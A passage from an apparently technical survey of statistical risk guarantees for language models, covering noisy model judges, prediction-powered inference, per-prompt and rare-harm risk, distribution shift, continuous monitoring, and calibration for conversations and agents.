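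*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) left open whether risk control tolerates grading errors. For right-or-wrong losses, the formula shows that this depends on the direction of the errors. If a grader flips every grade with the same small probability, then m = f, and the true risk stays below the limit as long as the limit is under 50%. An experiment in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this. With 5% of the calibration grades flipped at random, the system declined nearly half of the questions. With 10% flipped, it answered only 8.5% of them and never exceeded its limit. The paper presents this as robustness to noisy labels, which is true of random flips, but a grader that passes plausible errors and rarely fails a right answer can let the true risk exceed the limit.

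The shares m and f refer to the loss, which may depend on many grades. If a system draws 20 wrong answers to a prompt and the grader passes each with probability 2%, independently, then 33% of such sets count as containing an acceptable answer. For filters that delete doubtful statements, the concern is that the grader fails true statements. If it does so for 1% of them, again independently, almost 10% of flawless ten-statement answers count as containing an error.

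### Correcting the limit

A company that knows m and f can run the test at a stricter graded limit,

α′ = f + α(1 − m − f).

If the true limit is 5% and f = 0, the adjusted limit would be 4% when m is 20% and 2.5% when m is 50%. At δ = 5%, the smallest calibration set that can pass with no errors then grows from 59 shown answers to 74 when m is 20%, or 119 when m is 50%.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this shifted limit to test language models with imperfect judges. Rogan and Gladen used the underlying relation in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply their estimator to model judges.

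The difficulty is finding m. It has to be the share of wrong answers passed among the answers that clear the confidence threshold, since R and G refer to those answers only. Wrong answers that clear the threshold tend to be fluent and plausible, so they are also the ones most likely to deceive a grader. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong:

| | Wrong answers | Passed by the grader | m |
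|---|---|---|---|
| 200 answers withheld | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| 800 answers shown | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All 1,000 answers | 200 | 36 | 18% |

The grader finds 20 errors among the 800 shown answers, or 2.5%. Correcting this with the overall m of 18% gives 3.0%, but the true rate is 5%.

A company makes the same mistake when it measures m on one model and applies it to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that the correction magnifies such mismatches in proportion to 1/(1 − m − f), which is a factor of 2.5 when m = 50% and f = 10%.

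Estimating m among the shown answers takes a lot of human work, because few of those answers are wrong. If people check 600 shown answers and 5% are wrong, they have only 30 errors to estimate m from. If the grader passed six of the 30, the estimate is 20%, but the upper 95% confidence bound is about 36%. At that value, a graded limit of 5% allows a true risk of 7.8%. The company would also have to divide δ between this bound and the main test.

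Searching over many settings makes the problem worse, since m can differ between them. Suppose one prompt produces 6% wrong answers and the grader passes 10% of those, while another produces 9% wrong answers in a more persuasive style and the grader passes half of them. Their graded error rates are 5.4% and 4.5%. With a 5% limit and enough data, Learn-then-Test will certify the second prompt but not the first.

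### Deciding when to trust a model judge

A company can use a judge only where it is likely to be right, instead of correcting for its mistakes afterwards. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) do this in *Trust or Escalate*, with the same kind of test that certifies a confidence threshold for answers. Their judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, but only if its confidence reaches a threshold. The loss is 1 if the judge disagrees with the majority of human annotators. They certify the threshold with exact binomial bounds and fixed sequence testing.

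The confidence score comes from a method called Simulated Annotators. The judge answers the same question up to five times, each time after reading a few examples of one real annotator's preferences, and the score is the average probability it gives to the winning verdict. With GPT-4-turbo on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement from 22 to 10 percentage points. Examples with random preferences cut the gap to 11 points, so most of the gain didn't come from imitating people.

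If the first judge isn't confident enough, the case goes to a stronger and more expensive one with its own threshold. The order was Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, and the system abstained if none of them was confident. With 500 human-labelled cases for calibration, δ = 0.10 and 1,000 random splits, the results were:

| Task and target agreement | Method | Cases judged | Splits that met the target |
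|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR), 90% | GPT-4, threshold tuned without a test | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Summaries (TL;DR), 90% | Cascade with certified thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat answers (ChatArena), 85% | GPT-4, threshold tuned without a test | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chat answers (ChatArena), 85% | Cascade with certified thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The untested thresholds failed about half the time, as expected of a rule set exactly at the limit. When GPT-4 judged every chat case, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time.

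On chat answers, GPT-4 handled 17.5% of the cases that the cascade judged. The cost depends on the number of simulated annotators. The cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case when it used five, but about two-thirds as much when it used one, and it still judged 60.9% of cases. For an 80% target, a cascade without GPT-4 judged 68.3% of cases at an eighth of the cost. These judges are old, and a current model would probably agree with people more often, but the procedure doesn't depend on which models the cascade uses.

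Certified agreement still leaves a gap when the judge's verdicts serve as grades for another certificate. If the judge's grade differs from the true one for at most a share d of the shown answers, then

R ≤ G + d,

because every disagreement could be a wrong answer that the judge passed. A judge with 90% agreement and a graded limit of 5% would guarantee only that the true risk is at most 15%. To certify 5%, the company might need a judge with 98% agreement and a graded limit of 3%.

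The calibration set also has to include the cases on which the judge abstains. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each chat case and found that on average 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority where the cascade gave a verdict, compared with 81.5% where it abstained. The cases with verdicts are therefore clearer than average, and a calibration set made only of them would no longer represent future questions, so people have to grade the rest.

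### Letting the judge look things up

A judge's uncertainty may come from a missing fact that a web search could supply. Badshah and colleagues first ask the judge for a verdict without search results. If the uncertainty is above a first threshold, the system adds the top three results of a web search to the prompt and asks again. If the uncertainty of the second verdict is above a second threshold, the system abstains. They calibrate both thresholds together, and the risk is the share of wrong verdicts among all those the judge gives, with or without search results.

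They used 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, half of them for calibration. With Qwen3-8B as both the answering model and the judge, a 20% limit and δ = 0.05, the judge gave verdicts on the following shares of answers. The last column applies a correction for testing many pairs of thresholds:

| Benchmark | Own knowledge only | With search | With search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
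| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |

The headline figures, in the middle column, don't have the guarantee described in the abstract, because the procedure searches up to a million pairs of observed uncertainty values and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts, without correcting for the search. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and defend the uncorrected thresholds by noting that the observed error rates stayed within the limits. At a 10% limit, the corrected version accepted 1% of verdicts on TriviaQA and none on the other three benchmarks. The correction divides δ among up to a million overlapping pairs, which is far stricter than necessary. Ordering the pairs on separate data, as Pareto Testing does, would probably recover many of the lost acceptances.

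The contribution of the search itself is also less clear than it first appears. In one control, the judge received the search prompt with no results in it. On HotpotQA, with a 20% limit, it still gave verdicts on 57% of answers, compared with 5% under the ordinary prompt and 74% with real results. Most of the gain on that benchmark therefore came from the change of prompt. (The paper's text says that no control without retrieval exceeded 7%, which contradicts its own table.)

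The guarantee also assumes that search results remain equally useful after calibration. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches about three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the error rates stayed within the limits on both benchmarks they checked.

Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, assigned the "true" grades by comparing each answer with the reference answers. The certified quantity is therefore the judge's disagreement with Qwen2.5-7B, and the formula for m and f applies again, this time to Qwen2.5-7B's grading errors.

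### Many machine grades and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors introduced in 2023, combines cheap grades with reliable ones and doesn't require anyone to know m or f. A machine grades a large sample of answers, and people grade a small sample that the machine grades as well. The estimated risk is

(machine error rate on the large sample) + (human error rate − machine error rate, both on the small sample).

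Suppose the machine marks 5% of 2,000 answers as wrong. On 200 other answers, people find 14 errors (7%) and the machine finds 8 (4%). The machine undercounts errors by 3 percentage points on the small sample, so we add 3 points to its 5% on the large sample and estimate an error rate of 8%. This is higher than the 7% people found because the 200 answers were slightly easier than average, with the machine marking 4% of them wrong compared with 5% of the large sample.

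The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the machine grader is. Both samples come from the same population, so the two machine-graded error rates are equal on average and cancel, leaving the human-graded error rate. To estimate the selective error, both samples must contain only answers that clear the threshold, so that the correction reflects the machine's grading mistakes on those answers.

To use the idea in Learn-then-Test, the user pairs each human-graded answer with r machine-graded ones and applies the formula to each group. This gives a series of unbiased estimates of the risk, on which the user can bet as before. Accurate machine grades reduce the variance of these estimates. If the true risk is 10%, a human grade alone has a variance of 0.09. With ten machine grades for every human one, and machine grades that differ from human grades on 2% of answers, equally often in each direction,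 the combined variance is 0.029, so the user needs about a third as many human grades for the same precision. If the grades differ on 12% of answers, the variance rises to 0.129, and the estimates are less precise than with human grades alone.

*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) therefore uses the data to set how much weight the machine's grades receive. Its method, R-AutoEval+, multiplies both machine terms by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 it uses only human grades, and at ρ = 1 it uses the full correction. The estimate is unbiased for every ρ. A separate bettor plays with each of, say, ten values of ρ, and the bettors that have won the most so far receive most of the weight in the next round. In a simulation where the machine agreed with people 99%, 90% or 70% of the time, the weight settled around ρ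 = 0.9, 0.5 and 0, respectively.

R-AutoEval+ has been proven to need no more human grades than either fixed choice, but the proof holds only in the limit as δ approaches zero. With ten bettors and equal starting shares, the combined capital can be as little as a tenth of the best bettor's. This can be a considerable handicap at δ = 0.10, where the combined capital has to reach 10.

In the first R-AutoEval+ experiment, the goal was to find the most compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B that lost at most 10% in performance on TriviaQA. The test used 100 to 300 human-labelled questions and, for each of them, three questions labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. R-AutoEval+ certified smaller versions than human labels alone did, except when heavy compression of the labelling model made its labels poor. In that case, it matched the result from human labels.

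Farzaneh and Simeone tested how many labels such methods can save by simulating 20 configurations for a wireless base station with a 30% risk limit. With 80 true labels, the full correction certified 94% of the safe configurations. Using true labels alone certified 59%, and still less than 80% with 2,000 labels. R-AutoEval+ soon caught up with the full correction. A company using a model judge would probably save far fewer labels, because Farzaneh and Simeone built the simulated grader directly from the true losses, so the correction removed 99% of the variance in those losses.

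Machine grades also can't lower the minimum number of human grades needed to certify a strict limit. Even if the machine passes every answer and people find no errors, the company still needs 299 human grades at a 1% limit and δ = 5%, unless it assumes something about the machine's leniency. Machine grades reduce the human grading needed at looser limits, or when the company would otherwise need many more human grades than the minimum.

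### When competent people disagree

All these corrections treat the human grade as the truth. For a summary, a piece of medical advice or an explanation of why a war began, competent people may disagree, and no further checking will produce a single correct grade. The company then has to choose whose disagreement counts as an error. Suppose three of five qualified graders accept an answer:

| Rule | Loss |
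|---|---|
| The majority decides | 0 |
| The share of graders who reject it | 0.4 |
| One rejection is enough | 1 |

Learn-then-Test can certify a limit on any of the three, but the limits mean different things. Under the majority rule, which Jung and colleagues use, a system can meet a 5% limit even if two-fifths of readers would reject every answer it gives. The strictest rule depends on the number of graders, since a larger panel is more likely to include someone who objects.

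The share of rejections is the probability that a randomly chosen grader rejects a randomly chosen answer. A company can therefore assign one random grader to each answer and record only "accept" or "reject". The average loss is the same, and the exact binomial test applies. Quach and colleagues allow for this kind of randomness in their admission function. Using one grader per answer also makes better use of graders' time, because 500 grades on different answers give a more precise average than five grades on each of 100 answers.

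Under this rule, disagreement among graders puts a lower limit on the risk. If at least one in ten qualified people would object to the answer to a question, whatever that answer is, a system that answers only such questions can't have a risk below 10%. To meet a 5% limit, it would have to decline these questions or also answer enough less contested ones. The pool of graders is part of the grading rule, so if the company later replaces specialists with general readers, the old certificate no longer applies.

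## What the guarantee leaves out: individual prompts, rare harms and changed inputs

Even with perfect grades, Learn-then-Test limits only the average loss over the population the calibration set was drawn from. That average can be low even if the system often fails on some group of prompts, or causes a harm too rare to appear in the calibration set. If the inputs change, the average may no longer describe the answers users receive.

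### A good average with bad parts

Suppose a system gives wrong answers 2% of the time on 90% of prompts and 50% of the time on the other 10%. Its risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%, so it meets a 10% limit. If the harder 10% are questions about medicines for children, the parents who ask them get a wrong answer half the time.

A company that can identify such groups can set a limit for each one and use the largest p-value, as it does with several risks. But each group is then tested only on its own questions. A group that makes up a tenth of a 1,000-question calibration set has 100 questions, and at α = δ = 0.10 it can pass with at most five errors. If its true error rate were 5%, it would pass about 62% of the time. With ten such groups, the chance that all of them would pass is below 1%.

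Often the company doesn't know which prompts are difficult. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, limit other features of the losses besides their average, and most of these need no group labels. Two systems with the same average show the difference:

| Measure of the error rate per prompt | 2% on most prompts, 50% on a tenth | 6.8% on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.8% | 6.8% |
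| 95th percentile (value at risk) | 50% | 6.8% |
| Average over the worst tenth (conditional value at risk) | 50% | 6.8% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.64 | 0 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 if every prompt has the same loss and approaches 1 if a few prompts account for nearly all the loss. It should accompany a limit on the average loss, because a system that is equally bad on every prompt also scores 0.

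These measures can distinguish the two systems only if the loss is each prompt's error rate. With one right-or-wrong grade per prompt, both systems have a loss of 1 on 6.8% of prompts and 0 on the rest, so every measure is the same for both. The company would have to grade perhaps 20 answers to each prompt and use the share that are wrong as the loss. With continuous scores, such as toxicity, one answer per prompt is enough to find the worst answers, but not the prompts most likely to produce them.

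Learn-then-Test can certify a percentile limit without any new mathematics. A 95th percentile of at most 0.05 means that no more than 5% of losses exceed 0.05, so the user can count each larger loss as an error and run the exact binomial test. For the other measures, Zollo and colleagues first compute an upper bound on the whole quantile function Q(β), the loss that a share β of cases do not exceed. They then put this bound into

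R = ∫ Ψ(β) Q(β) dβ, with β running from 0 to 1,

where the weights Ψ determine the measure. Equal weights give the average, and a weight of 10 above β = 0.9 and zero below it gives the average over the worst tenth. The Gini coefficient needs a lower bound on Q as well.

### Choosing instructions for a chatbot

Zollo and colleagues used these bounds to choose a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each user's question. Their main experiment had 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 validation queries. Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, wrote the replies, and two other models rated their toxicity and helpfulness. They required at least 92.5% of replies to have a toxicity score of 0.05 or lower, with δ = 0.05.

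The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded this limit on test data. The most helpful certified prompt stayed within it, although the two prompts differed by only a few friendly phrases. When asked about sabotaging a roller coaster, the model gave a harmful answer with the first prompt and refused with the second. This is only one example, but it shows that a prompt with a high average helpfulness score can still produce a harmful answer.

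Another experiment tested summaries of patients' questions for doctors, using 500 validation examples and limiting the Gini coefficient of the losses to 0.33. The certified instructions spread the losses more evenly than the instructions with the best average score, but had a somewhat worse average score. For program writing, Zollo and colleagues bounded only the average error rate of instructions they had already chosen. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound was close to the error rate on test tasks.

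### Harms too rare to appear in the sample

A company might accept one wrong answer in ten but want no more than one answer in 100,000 to contain dangerous instructions. To certify the second limit at δ = 5%, the test needs about 300,000 graded answers, none of them harmful. If only 1,000 answers are graded and none is harmful, the test rules out only rates above 0.3%, so a service that gives a million answers a day could still give up to 3,000 harmful ones daily.

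*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval is usually zero for rare harms. If a sample contains no instances of a certain harm, we therefore can't tell whether the model never causes it or occasionally does.

Drawing one answer per prompt can also make a dangerous prompt look safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given query. The method draws answers from a deliberately unsafe model and weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose a tenth of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and each is 10,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's harm rate is then about one in 100,000, and a few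 hundred draws from the unsafe model may be enough to estimate it.

The unsafe model must produce every kind of harm that the original does, or the estimate will miss some. The weights also have no natural upper limit, so the usual p-values for bounded losses don't apply. Importance sampling is useful for finding rare harms and estimating their frequency, but it doesn't by itself provide a Learn-then-Test certificate.

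Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They estimate how likely each query is to produce a given harmful behaviour and find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts work for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. This takes far less data than a certificate, but the forecasts hold only if the trend continues beyond the tested range.

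A company can also concentrate its grading where it expects harm. If questions about toxic chemicals make up 0.1% of traffic, certifying a 1% limit for them takes at least 299 graded answers. Their contribution to the overall rate is then at most one in 100,000. This limits the rate for the whole service only if other questions never lead to the same harm, which the test can't check.

The guarantee doesn't cover attackers, who choose prompts because they work rather than drawing them from the calibration population. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, an attacker who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, and can then pass it on. Companies hire people to attack their models before release, a practice called red teaming, and can calibrate on the prompts these people write. The guarantee then applies to similar attacks. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge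 that a company probably can't sample from the true distribution of attacks, since attacks that are easy to anticipate would hardly be adversarial.

### Reweighting old examples

Inputs can also change without an attacker. If the difficult prompts in the first example grow from 10% to 40% of all prompts, the risk rises from 6.8% to 21.2%, even though the model and threshold stay the same.

Zollo and colleagues extend their method to this case. The company has graded examples from the old population and ungraded inputs from the new one. The procedure has four steps:

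1. A classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones. Its output gives each graded example a weight, which is how many times more common that kind of input is in the new population. Here the weight is 4 for difficult prompts and 2/3 for easy ones.
2. The procedure keeps each example with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. Of 1,000 examples, it keeps all 100 difficult ones and about 150 of the 900 easy ones, so two-fifths of the remaining sample is difficult.
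3. It computes the usual bound from the remaining examples.
4. It loosens the bound to allow for errors in the estimated weights.

This example loses three-quarters of its graded data, and a larger change would lose more. Reweighting also requires every new kind of input to have occurred in the old data, because it can't weight examples that don't exist. The loss on a given input must also have the same distribution as before. If a tax law changes, an answer that was graded as correct can become wrong, and reweighting the old grades can't reveal the error.

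Zollo and colleagues tried the method with 40,000 scored ordinary conversations and 38,961 unscored red-team prompts. They bounded the median toxicity of the replies to the red-team prompts, allowing a 5% chance that the bound would fail and another 5% chance that the weights would fail. The actual median was 0.00083. The bound from ordinary conversations was 0.00078, which was slightly too low. The reweighted bound was 0.01541, which was valid but almost 19 times the actual value. A median is also a weak safety target, because nearly half of the replies could be extremely toxic without affecting it.

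### Thresholds that move to another dataset

Kotte tested thresholds that were calibrated on one dataset and used on another. Thresholds for finding names were calibrated on news text and used on social media or Wikipedia, and others were calibrated on trivia questions and used on search questions. The loss limit was 10%, but the models' average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%. With fixed thresholds, loss exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers.

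Adaptive conformal inference did no better. It makes the threshold slightly stricter after a wrong answer and slightly looser otherwise. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign, presumably a misprint.) Kotte tried seven step sizes, and each violated the limit in 14 of the 16 transfers. The method targets wrong answers as a share of all questions, not the selective error. Like any system, it must also decline a minimum share of questions, which ranges from 33% to 82% at these loss rates.

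Adaptation was more useful when the data changed gradually. With the data in their original order, fixed thresholds exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 configurations, while adaptive thresholds exceeded it in only one.

Kotte also ran a monitor on the same 16 transfers, and it never exceeded the limit. For each threshold, the monitor grades every answer that would clear it, including those users never see, and computes an upper bound on the average risk that holds at all times simultaneously. The system uses a threshold only while its bound is within the limit. In these transfers the monitor certified no threshold, so it avoided violations by withholding answers. In easier cases, such as data extraction with a 10% limit, it let through 65% to 97% of outputs.

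The monitor bounds an average over past answers, so it is slow to detect a sudden change. Suppose a threshold has had a 2% error rate over 10,000 answers and the rate then jumps to 50%. The running average reaches 10% only after another 2,000 answers, half of them wrong. Because the bound includes a safety margin, the monitor would stop the system somewhat earlier, but hundreds of wrong answers would already have reached users.

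Kotte argues that grades on shown answers alone can't support such a guarantee, because an adversary could make the first shown answer wrong. The same adversary would defeat a system that grades every answer, since that system must also choose whether to show an answer before the answer is graded. In practice, the advantage of grading withheld answers is that it provides evidence about a looser threshold before users are exposed to it.

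### Monitoring a system that keeps changing

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital that updates its question-answering model every week. Its contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and citations. The hospital wants to monitor its compliance continuously, which ordinary p-values don't allow.

The method runs a betting test for each of 15 thresholds. Each checked answer that clears a threshold changes that threshold's capital, as in the earlier betting tests. A threshold passes when its capital reaches 30/δ, and the system uses the most permissive threshold that has passed. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error rate among released answers never exceeds the limit by more than an allowance for drift plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released.

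The default stakes are very small when the limit is strict. With a 5% limit and δ = 0.10, a threshold needs about 2,060 right answers in a row to pass, compared with 220 at the largest stake the method permits. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the bets on calibration data.

As with Kotte's monitor, the company must also check withheld answers to collect evidence about looser thresholds. A rule-based check takes very few resources, but having people grade every answer would remove much of the benefit of automation. The company can instead check a random sample of answers, though checking one in ten makes certification take up to ten times as long.

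The method still assumes that, within a monitoring period, the most permissive safe threshold may become looser but not stricter. The basic version never withdraws a certificate, so it can't respond if the questions become harder. Another version cancels all certificates at times fixed in advance and starts again, using up roughly 100 to 400 answers each time.

On eight benchmarks, Conformal Selective Acting broke no limit in 480 simulated streams. Khosravi and Huo also rearranged questions from two benchmarks into 16 difficult orders, with ten runs of each:

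| Method | Orders with any violation | Orders in which it answered nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Learn-then-Test | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The abstract describes the new method as non-refusing in every case, but nine of its results were empty. It answered some questions in the other seven orders, and it was the only method without a violation. In another test, where the models were still learning between rounds, none of the 100 runs broke a limit. However, those runs reshuffled recorded answers, which removes much of the change over time.

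### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, one misunderstanding can spoil every later answer, so the answers are not independent. Suppose a company grades 100 conversations of ten answers each, and the answers within a conversation are either all correct or all wrong. If it treats them as 1,000 independent examples, the exact test at α = δ = 0.10 permits 87 errors, or at most eight bad conversations. A system with a true error rate of 10% would have eight or fewer bad conversations about 32% of the time, so the real failure probability is more than three times δ.

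The remedy is to treat each conversation as one example, as *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) does for an average guarantee. The answers within a conversation can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the conversations are independent. This leaves the company with 100 examples instead of 1,000. It also has to decide what counts as a failed conversation, and longer conversations, like longer answers, have more chances to fail.

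Agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, raise a further problem because their actions change what they see next. A recorded run therefore can't show what would have happened at a different threshold. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) instead run every candidate threshold on every calibration task from the beginning. Their simulated robot arm asks an expert for the next movement whenever its uncertainty exceeds the threshold, and the loss is 1 if the whole task fails. Learn-then-Test certifies thresholds with the exact binomial test, dividing δ equally among the candidates, and the robot uses the certified threshold with the fewest requests for help.

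The robot reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task collection, and reached 78.9% instead of 80% in the other. The targets were modest, at 35% to 40% for the longest tasks. With one model, the robot completed 72.0% of tasks when it asked for help on 49% of steps on average, compared with 62.8% without help and 65.5% when it asked equally often at random. More caution doesn't always reduce the risk, since random help slightly lowered the success rate in one collection, from 72.0% to 70.8%.

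*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents. One threshold determines when a small model stops reasoning, and another determines when it passes a step to a larger model. Each complete run yields a reward and the share of steps passed on, and Learn-then-Test certifies limits on the averages of both. On three benchmarks, the method reduced the small model's reasoning by 43% to 65% compared with calibrating only the second threshold.

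Whole runs take a lot of compute, so calibration sets tend to be small. The programming experiment used about 154 problems to test 45 pairs of thresholds. To certify a success rate of 69% at δ = 0.10, the system had to solve about 80% of the problems using a given pair. If no pair passes, the deferral thresholds are set to unlimited and the small model works alone. This keeps the use of the larger model within budget but doesn't guarantee the success rate.

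The loss also has to include failures at intermediate steps if the company cares about them. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, consider agents that reach an acceptable answer from an irrelevant document or a faulty tool result. They combine risk scores from all the steps and use conformal risk control to decide which runs to accept, so their guarantee holds only on average. In a test with an 8% limit and harder document searches than in calibration, a threshold based on the final answer alone accepted runs with hidden or visible failures in 31.7% of cases. Scoring the whole run reduced this to almost zero but raised the share of runs stopped or sent for review from 45% to 69%. Most of their tests simulate the agent, so these rates may not carry over to real agents.

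An agent's runs also stop being independent if it remembers earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues let their robot store the expert's corrections, which changes how it behaves on later tasks even though its weights stay the same. They therefore hold the memory fixed for a round of tasks, update it, and recalibrate on new tasks before the next round. To keep the overall failure probability at δ, they divide it among the rounds. If δ = 0.10 is split evenly over five rounds, each calibration has to pass at 0.02, and the company must pay for a new set of complete runs each time.
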